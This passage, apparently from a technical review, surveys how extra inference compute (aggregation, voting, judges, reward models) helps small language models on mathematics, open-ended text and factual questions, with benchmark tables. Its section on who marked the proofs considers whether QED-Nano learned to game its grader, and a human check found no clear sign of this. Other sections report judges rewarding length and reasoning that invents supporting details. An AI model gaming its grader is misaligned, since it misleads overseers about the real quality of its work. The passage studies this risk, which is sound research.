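| PaCoRe-8B, medium | 92.5 (908) | 92.9 (869) | 77.3 (1,080) | 1.4 (1,280) | 76.7 (659) | 14.6 (694) | 45.7 (45) |
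| PaCoRe-8B, high | 93.7 (1,873) | 94.5 (1,796) | 78.4 (2,258) | 2.3 (2,679) | 78.2 (1,391) | 16.0 (1,451) | 48.0 (95) |

PaCoRe-8B's clearest win was on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with short answers, where it outscored every other model and beat GPT-5 by 5.5 points. It solved almost none of the Apex problems, even with 2.7 million tokens per problem.

Outside mathematics the small model fell behind. In programming it beat two of the larger models but finished 5.3 points below GPT-5. It scored below all five larger models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, and on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Extra inference raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 to 16.0, but many of those questions need specialist knowledge, which more attempts can't supply. On MultiChallenge, extra inference added almost 15 points,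 even though neither stage of PaCoRe's own training used conversations, but the model still trailed GPT-5 by 23 points.

PaCoRe-8B also uses far more compute than the model it matches. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N rule PaCoRe-8B's 1.8 million tokens on an HMMT problem take about 20 times as much computation as Qwen3-235B's single answer. No one tested the larger model with 20 answers to combine.

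PaCoRe-8B's best score is 19 points higher than RLVR-8B's score with a single answer. Both the extra chains and the 700 extra training steps contributed to that gain, but the results table doesn't show how much each added because it has no score for a single answer from PaCoRe-8B. Voting gained at most 10.5 points, which gives a rough idea of how much extra inference could add without the new training.

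### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Every chain in PaCoRe's second round reads the same 32 conclusions. Recursive Self-Aggregation gives each new attempt a different small sample of the earlier ones instead. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, designed it for models with no special training in combining answers. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

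1. The model writes 16 independent solutions.
2. For each of 16 new solutions, the system picks four of the existing ones at random.
3. The model reads the problem and those four solutions and writes an improved one. The 16 new solutions replace the old ones.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3, for ten rounds in all, and then returns one of the final 16 at random.

The method has no scorer, so it relies on the model to identify which parts of the four solutions are correct as it reads them. Even a solution with a wrong answer may contain a useful step.

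Suppose that only one of the 16 solutions contains the key idea, and that the model always keeps the idea when it appears in a solution it is given. Each new solution draws on a random group of four, so it has a 4 in 16 chance of containing the idea, and on average four of the next 16 do. The chance that none do is 0.75^16, or about 1%. If four do, a random group of four includes at least one of them 73% of the time, which brings the number to about 12 in the second round. After a third round, nearly all 16 contain the idea. An error that the model consistently accepts as correct spreads just as quickly.

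An idea needs more rounds to spread when there are more solutions but the group size stays the same. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, a larger population started with higher coverage, but its average accuracy took longer to catch up. In mathematics, coverage stayed fairly stable over the rounds while accuracy rose towards it. So the method mostly identifies correct answers that some attempt has already reached, as a verifier does in other methods. The largest benefit came from reading two solutions instead of one, and groups of more than three added little on most tasks.

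Recursive Self-Aggregation was tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without further training. In the table, majority voting uses as many solutions as Recursive Self-Aggregation, and self-refinement rewrites a single solution for ten rounds.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
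| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| One round of aggregation | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

With these scores, the 4B model matched DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on some of the tests. Voting did slightly better on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, but it can't work on LiveCodeBench because two correct programs are rarely identical.

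### Training a 4B model to write proofs

Mathematical proofs have the same problem. A system can't take a vote on proofs, and QED-Nano writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical English, so it can't use a proof checker such as Lean either. Qu and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, Hugging Face, ETH Zurich and Project Numina, built it from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which was good at finding answers but often "proved" them by circular reasoning or by trying a few examples.

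The team first had DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685B model built for olympiad mathematics, write 7,500 proofs for about 4,300 problems, then fine-tuned the small model on these proofs. A smaller set with one correct proof per problem gave better results than the full 7,500, so they used that version for the next stage.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each proof, so the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. The schemes follow the olympiad's seven-point scale. For example, the scheme for proving that a certain sequence eventually repeats gives one point for a bound on the number of divisors, four for showing that the sequence can't grow forever, and two for showing that it must then repeat. During training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b graded 16 attempts per problem against these schemes. In a test on 60 of the training problems, its marks differed from Gemini's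 by 1.2 points on average, after an adjustment for how strict each grader was on each problem.

The small model was also trained to work from summaries. It reasoned for a while, another 4B model summarized its progress, and the first model continued from the problem and the summary alone. Training on three such turns barely changed how well the small model did in one turn, but made it better at using additional turns.

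Qu and colleagues used Recursive Self-Aggregation only when they tested the finished model. Their one change to the method was to have a language model compare the proofs in pairs, in a knockout tournament, instead of returning a random solution from the last round. The next table shows the score after each stage and, for comparison, the scores of larger models without such a procedure.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
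|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on the 685B model's proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| QED-Nano with Recursive Self-Aggregation | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 34.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 (685B) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
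| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

With aggregation, QED-Nano roughly matched its 685B teacher on all three tests. It was within two points of Gemini 3 Pro on IMO-ProofBench but further behind on the others.

A single proof attempt on IMO-ProofBench took 94,000 tokens on average, and the full procedure took 2.05 million, about 22 times as many. Continuing from summaries for three turns took only 237,000 tokens but scored only 44.0. The DeepSeek-Math-V2 procedure, in which the model repeatedly marks its own proofs and rewrites the best ones, scored 54.0 with 1.6 million tokens. The difference between that score and Recursive Self-Aggregation's is smaller than the 5.9-point spread that Qu and colleagues give for the latter. The DeepSeek procedure is less suitable for problems that need only an answer. On IMO-AnswerBench it lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3 to 58.3 because it rejected correct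 answers that skipped steps.

### Who marked the proofs

Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs for these scores. It also wrote the marking schemes used to train QED-Nano and was one of the models compared. QED-Nano might have learned to write proofs that Gemini scores highly, and Gemini might have scored its own proofs too high.

To check for the first problem, an experienced evaluator from the QED-Nano team marked a sample of proofs by hand. The sample included proofs from QED-Nano alone and with the DeepSeek procedure, but none from Gemini or from the version with Recursive Self-Aggregation that produced the headline scores. The evaluator found no clear sign that the model had learned to trick the grader, and mostly agreed with Gemini's marks. They disagreed widely only on a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where Gemini gave the proof full marks and the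 evaluator gave it zero because of errors in a very long calculation with many missing steps. The evaluator's notes on individual problems also describe several smaller cases in which Gemini was too lenient.

The evaluator's own marks support the claim that extra inference helps. On eight problems from IMO-ProofBench and the first five from the 2025 IMO, QED-Nano earned 32 of 91 points alone and 55 with the DeepSeek procedure. Seven of those 55 points are less certain, because the evaluator found one geometry proof too complicated to check and accepted Gemini's verdict. Most of the gain came from the model repairing its mistakes. On one problem, its single attempt got stuck repeating an equation and scored zero, but the longer procedure produced a complete proof.

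The procedure could also lower the score. On one inequality, QED-Nano alone scored six points. With the procedure it scored none, because the model calculated a function's first derivative, called it the second, and based its proof on a property the function doesn't have. Its own checks missed the error. On the five IMO problems, the longer procedure scored 14 of 35 points, and its answer to the first problem was wrong.

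### What training added and what inference added

On IMO-ProofBench, the 4B model improved by 36.5 points in total. Fine-tuning on the teacher's proofs added 19.1 points, reinforcement learning added 0.5, and Recursive Self-Aggregation at inference added 16.9. The same stages added 13.8, 11.6 and 17.7 points on ProofBench, and 1.7, 10.0 and 9.0 on IMO-AnswerBench. Inference therefore accounts for a little over two-fifths of the improvement on each test.

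This division depends on the order of the stages. Qu and colleagues' table has no score for the starting model with Recursive Self-Aggregation, so the method's gain might have been larger or smaller without the training. It would have had weak proofs to combine, since the starting model's were often circular.

Both models gained much of their ability from models that other developers had trained. The 4B model learned to write proofs from a 685B model, and its later rewards depended on grading schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. PaCoRe-8B also got its long reasoning from frontier models. As with rStar-Math, a team repeating either project can download or rent those models instead of training them, but neither result shows that a developer could reach the same level without them.

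Training can also reduce the gain from extra compute at inference. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their 4B model ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only direct answers. With Recursive Self-Aggregation, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on four of five tests. When the training also included problems with four candidate solutions attached, the model beat the untrained one on four of five. It improved a lot at programming, although the training data contained no programming problems.

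Hamid and colleagues go further and train the independent attempts too. Their method rewards each attempt according to how well the model does after reading it alongside others, so a wrong attempt with a useful idea can still earn credit. Under Recursive Self-Aggregation, their 4B model scored up to 13.5% higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget. Under majority voting, the two did about equally well. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta take a similar approach in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). They reward the attempts for coverage, so that the attempts don't all try the same thing, and the final answer for being right.

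*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested whether training can give a small model the benefits of extra inference without the extra tokens. The researchers arranged 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B in a tree, where the lowest calls solve the problem independently and each higher call writes a new solution from the ones below it. This scored 43.6% on competition mathematics. They then trained the same model to write out the whole procedure in a single pass, and its accuracy leveled off near 36%. A 4B model with the same training closed the gap.

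Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In a search, each call to the model may do something simple, such as checking whether one step can follow another, while the surrounding program records which steps have been tried. They prove that a model with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of thought can't reproduce every such search by itself, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. In practice, a larger model or a longer chain of thought can make up the difference. Some of the benefit of repeated calls may therefore be impossible to train into a small model unless it also writes a longer chain of thought.

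### The frontier models in these comparisons

Hu and colleagues published their comparison in January 2026, when GPT-5 was about five months old. Gemini 3 Pro was about the same age when QED-Nano appeared in April. By then, Qu and colleagues were already writing that recent models, such as GPT-5.4, score close to the maximum on AIME and HMMT. Proprietary systems had also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO, where QED-Nano earned 14 of the first 35 points with the DeepSeek procedure.

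Frontier models have since moved well beyond contest problems. Hamid and colleagues, writing in September 2026, mention that large models using a lot of inference compute had resolved the Erdős unit distance problem, which had been open for about 80 years. Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly all the contest problems in Yang and colleagues' price comparison, at about ten cents each. PaCoRe-8B and QED-Nano matched the frontier models of late 2025 in only one field, and on contests that soon became too easy to tell the best models apart.

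Large models can also use these procedures. Venkatraman and colleagues applied Recursive Self-Aggregation to Gemini 3 Flash on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. The model's score rose from 37.8% to 59.3%. This was higher than the score of Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own system for heavy inference, at about a tenth of the cost.

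## Open-ended text, where no program can check the answer

An explanation, a piece of advice or an essay has no final number to vote on and no tests to run. To write better by making many attempts, a small model needs attempts that differ in quality and a judge that can tell which is best. A short formula shows how the two combine. If the true quality of the answers to one question and the judge's scores for them follow a joint normal distribution, returning the highest-scoring of N answers beats an average answer by:

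- expected gain = r × s × m

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) in quality among the answers, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. The last factor, m, is how many standard deviations the best of N answers lies above the average. It is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. If s is one point on a ten-point scale and r is 0.3, the answer the judge picks from 16 will be about half a point better than average. If s is only a fifth of a point, the gain is about a tenth of a point. Because m grows slowly, extra attempts can't make up for near-identical answers or a poor judge.

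### Voting by meaning

In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested voting on three small models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. All three were instruction-tuned, which means that their developers had trained them on examples of helpful responses. The 250 prompts came in three tiers:

- 50 mathematics problems with exact answers
- 80 questions that have a known answer but need a reply in prose, nearly all from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions
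- 120 open-ended prompts from a public collection called Dolly-15k, including brainstorming, creative writing and general questions

Each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt, and the researchers compared results using the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 or all 64. Two good pieces of advice rarely use the same words, so the system compares answers by meaning. A small separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system groups answers whose embeddings are close together and returns the most central answer in the largest group. For mathematics, it compares only the final answers. GPT-4o mini then scored the chosen prose answers from 1 to 10 but did not help choose them.

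The table gives the best result at any number of samples, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Mathematics: one answer | Mathematics: voting | Known answer in prose: one answer | Known answer in prose: voting | Open-ended: one answer | Open-ended: voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 6.36 | 6.56 | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 5.79 | 5.92 | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 6.21 | 6.54 | 7.92 | 8.10 |

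On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, voting over 32 answers raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended text, no model gained more than 0.30 points out of ten. Qwen's gain there was clearly above zero only with all 64 answers, and it had no reliable gain on prose questions with known answers.

The answers were so alike that there was little to vote on. All 64 of Qwen's replies to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed. On the median open-ended prompt, 97% of its answers fell into one group.

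The study is limited because all the open-ended prompts came from one source, the models tested were small, and a language model did the scoring. Two people who scored 100 answers without seeing that model's scores ranked them similarly (a correlation of 0.79), but scored them about 1.6 points lower on average. Ahmed and Elafifi also scored only the answers that a method had chosen, so nobody knows how good the best of the 64 was. A good judge might have found a better answer than the most central one, which is the most typical.

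### How instruction tuning removes variety

Ahmed and Elafifi examined whether the answers were alike because the model was small or because it was instruction-tuned. Answers from the 7B version of Qwen were just as alike, with a median of 100% in one group, though this test used only 20 prompts. For the 3B base model, before instruction tuning, the largest group held just 38% of answers.

The gap between 38% and 97% is probably overstated. The paper reports using eight answers per prompt for both models, but eight answers can't produce a median of 97%, so that figure probably comes from the 64-answer runs. In a smaller test with eight answers from each model, the shares were 75% and 100%. The base model's writing was also much worse, so some of its variety may have been rambling.

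Better evidence comes from Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) had each copy write 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on example answers | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
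|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned from the reasoning of two larger models, which is also how many small models learn to reason at length. Switching off its reasoning didn't bring the variety back. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model contained about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for both finished versions. But a judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Instruction tuning improves the average answer but leaves less to gain from repeated attempts.

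Larger models have the same problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones with ordinary prompting.

Measurements based on embeddings can overstate how similar answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended questions, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed this result and found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also exceed 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. The repetition is still real, since 80.5% of the 750 metaphors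 about time that 15 models wrote compared it to a river. The 97% figure for Qwen also depends on embeddings, so it is best read as an upper limit on how similar the content was.

### Attempts to bring variety back

Sampling more varied answers did not solve the problem. Ahmed and Elafifi raised Qwen's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, which makes the model choose less probable words more often. A single answer then scored 0.81 points lower, and voting won back only 0.17, which could be chance. That left voting 0.64 points below a single answer at the normal temperature. Voting over the base model's varied answers scored 6.20, compared with 7.75 for one answer from the instruction-tuned model.

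Changing the prompt may do less harm. Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and they didn't test how good the metaphors were. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level.

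Their own remedy is to train the model to write a short note on topic and content before each text, and instruction tuning leaves the note-writing part alone. A 2.5B model trained this way recovered about 85% of the story variety that ordinary tuning removes. The method starts in pretraining, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use it.

### How well judges choose

A judge model can prefer one answer to another even when both say much the same thing. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

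Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, but much of that came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which made the scores look more useful than they were. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers tied.

By the formula, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures should equal its correlation with quality among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 prompts come close to this:

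| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The answers in these tests came from models of different sizes or with different instructions. Someone running a small model would choose among answers from that model alone, which is harder. In a 24-prompt pilot of this setup, the judge captured 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, and the reference scores are only estimates of quality.

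Asking the judge to compare answers directly avoids most ties. On pairs of answers, this raised GPT-5's share of the gain from 21% to 61%, although some pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Small models are weak judges of their own work. Ahmed and Elafifi also had Qwen2.5-3B read its own answers and pick the one most consistent with the rest. On open-ended prompts, this raised the score by 0.33 points with 8 answers and not at all with 64. In mathematics, with 16 answers, it lowered accuracy by 12 points. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that small models could produce successful attempts at command-line tasks but were much worse than the larger GLM-5.2 at recognizing them.

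Training can help small models choose among candidate answers. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained 1.7B models to do this in mathematics and programming, and they also learned to choose among answers from stronger models. But that training relied on automatic checks to show which choices were right, and essays have no such checks.

### Reward models that reason, and rubrics

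Developers can instead train a judge, called a reward model, on human preferences. Older reward models read an answer and output a number, while newer ones write out their reasoning first. The model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) writes criteria suited to the question, compares the answers against them, and then gives scores. It can also use extra test-time compute by repeating this process several times and combining the results.

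Choosing among more answers still brings modest gains. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), picking the best of 16 answers instead of the best of 2 raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 86.4 to 88.5, though the error ranges overlap.

A rubric replaces one overall score with several narrower questions. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria from physicians. A model of 4 to 8 billion parameters writes several replies and combines them into a new one. It then turns that reply into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer about high blood pressure recommends seeing a healthcare provider. A separate judge marks each reply against the criteria, and the marks serve as rewards for further training. After training, a single reply from the model was at least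 as good as the earlier combined reply and took as little as one-ninth of the compute per question.

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model without a separate judge. Fixed copies of the model write the criteria and mark the answers, and the system drops criteria that fail to separate better answers from worse ones. The reward uses the probability that the marking copy assigns to "pass", which avoids the ties that a plain pass or fail can produce. With 4B and 9B models, this raised HealthBench scores by up to 20.6 points. That is far more than voting achieved in the study of three small models, but the results aren't comparable because SERPO's gain comes from training as well as sampling. It repeatedly updates the model's parameters on the test prompts, without using reference answers.

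### When the judge prefers length or style

Reward models can give answers higher scores for length, many paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, whether or not these help the reader. The effect of length is often mild. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31.

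Even a mild preference in the judge matters more as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the ideal length is 400, and the judge prefers 600. The judge's choice from 4 answers averages about 400 words, the ideal length, but its choice from 64 averages about 530. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, prove a general version of this for a simplified mathematical model. In that model, more samples always help if the judge's preferences are close to the truth, but if they are far off, going beyond an optimal number of samples makes the result worse. They saw the same pattern when small language models answered mathematics questions and another model judged the answers.

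Judges may also share the tastes of the model that grades the final result. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judges on two sets of instructions. On average, the judges' choices improved results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answers followed the instructions.

### When the judge is larger than the writer

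In the same study, larger judges were much more useful. Each judge chose among ten answers to each task in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Two 8B judges closed about 4% of the gap between the model's default answer and the best of the ten, while their 70B versions closed about 17%. On instruction following alone, size mattered less, and even judges much smaller than the model that wrote the answers helped on average.

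A large judge, like a large process reward model, can easily use most of the compute. If a 3B model writes 16 answers and a 70B judge reads each one once, the judge uses 96% of the total. The 70B model could have written 16 answers itself with the same compute. Reading is faster than writing and usually costs less per token, so using the large model only as a judge may still save time or money. But this isn't a small model matching a large one, because anyone who can run the judge could have it write the answer.

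A small model can work without a larger one if the larger one helps only during training, as Gemini 3 Pro did by writing the marking schemes for QED-Nano.

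## Factual questions, where the answer must already be in the model

A model can reason only from the question and what training stored in its parameters. It can work out a sum it has never seen by applying the rules of arithmetic. But no rule gives the year in which a small museum opened, so a model that never stored the year can't derive it with a longer chain of thought. Larger models can store more facts, so a small model should reach a ceiling on such questions that extra inference can't raise. PaCoRe-8B's low score on Humanity's Last Exam is consistent with this argument.

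### How much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured storage by training models on facts in a fixed form, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. Morris and colleagues (2025) later estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. These figures imply the following limits:

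| Model size | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 billion bits (0.25 GB) | 3.6 billion bits (0.45 GB) |
| 100B | 200 billion bits (25 GB) | 360 billion bits (45 GB) |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that picking one founding year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B model could hold about 220 million founding years and a 100B model about 22 billion, if they stored nothing else. Real models also need parameters for grammar and reasoning, and they have to see a fact many times to store it well. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model could hold rose in proportion to its size, and also rose with repeated reading, up to about 1,000 readings. Li cites that paper's estimate that memorizing the public database Wikidata would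 take about a trillion parameters and 100 readings.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model has room for more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, but ordinary training text contains much more than encyclopedia facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The 1B version had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27B version.

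Li tested 93 downloadable models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, an 8B model would score about 32 points lower than an 800B model. The test somewhat exaggerates how closely knowledge follows size, because Li used six models of increasing size to set the levels and dropped any question that a smaller one answered and a larger one missed.

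For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total size predicted the score better than active size did. Qwen3-30B-A3B can therefore store more facts than a 3B model that does about as much arithmetic per token.

Newer small models haven't caught up on facts as they have on reasoning. On reasoning benchmarks, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which could be due to chance.

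### A proof of the ceiling

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn the argument into a theorem. They consider a fact that can't be inferred from any other, with m equally likely answers. Suppose the trained model holds I bits of information about which answer is right. A procedure can question the model as often as it likes, but everything it learns about the answer comes from the model, so it can never end up with more than I bits. A standard inequality then limits its accuracy:

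- accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(m)

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂(m) is 10. A model that holds 4 bits of information about the answer can't be right more than half the time, however long it reasons. With no information, the formula gives a limit of 10%, which is loose because a random guess is right only once in 1,024 tries on average.

The theorem covers long chains of thought, repeated attempts and voting. It doesn't cover a search engine or a verifier with access to the answer, because both add outside information. It also doesn't rule out gains from reasoning when a direct answer uses only part of the information stored in the model.

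### Longer reasoning on factual benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without search or other tools. One of their benchmarks, SimpleQA, asks for single facts, such as who received a particular award in 2010. Another, FRAMES, has questions that often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most models to say "I don't know" when unsure.

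The table shows six models with thinking off and then with thinking on at a low or default setting. "Wrong" means the model gave an incorrect answer instead of declining. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
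| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 |

Thinking roughly doubled the two small Qwen models' scores on FRAMES, where they had facts to combine. It didn't improve their scores on SimpleQA, though they gave fewer wrong answers because they declined more often. Part of GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES came from answering more often, since it had declined 75% of the questions with thinking off.

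Once thinking was on, additional thinking rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the lower limit had often cut them off before they finished.

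Longer reasoning often produced more invented answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its reasoning first said that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then added made-up supporting details until the wording became "fairly sure". The eventual wrong answer also appeared earlier at high effort, on average 17% of the way through the reasoning instead of 46%.

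By contrast, a distilled 14B model's wrong answers fell by 12 points as its reasoning grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, but in 89% of the cases where an error disappeared, the model had declined to answer. Declining more often makes a small model safer to use, but no more knowledgeable. Majority voting had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B. Voting over 15 samples didn't consistently improve its accuracy, and when it removed a wrong answer on SimpleQA, the new answer was "I don't know" 97% of the time.

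### Results by subject

Hariri and colleagues also sampled 80 answers to each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, with 50 questions from each of 72 fields. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b was right 45% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 21% in aquaculture to 77% in mathematics. It answered 341 questions correctly in all 80 attempts. It never answered 650 of the questions correctly, so its coverage was 82%. On 186 competition mathematics problems, the same model at the same setting had a coverage of 94%.

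The gap in what the model knows is probably larger than these coverage figures suggest, because SuperGPQA is multiple-choice and competition problems aren't. On a ten-option question, 80 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, so the model wasn't guessing at random on the 650 questions. It kept choosing among the wrong options, and more attempts or a vote would be unlikely to correct that. But the fields' questions differ in difficulty as well as in how much knowledge they need, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of missing facts.

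### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. To tell this apart from a missing fact, Calderon and colleagues test the same fact in two ways:

1. They give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and have it continue the sentence or answer a direct question. Thinking is off. If more than half of eight responses are right on either task, they count the fact as stored.
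2. They ask about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they ask where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the model usually gets all four questions right, they count the fact as known.

A fact that passes the first test but fails the second is hard to reach. The first test can be wrong, because the passage may help the model guess the answer, or may not be enough to bring out a fact the model holds. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

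The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those that weren't stored. Some of that 5% to 20% may be educated guesses, or facts that the first test missed.

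In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how reasoning helps by switching it on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 mostly simple factual questions. Reasoning raised coverage for every model, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B at some numbers of attempts on a corrected version of SimpleQA.

Part of the benefit came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and shrank beyond that.

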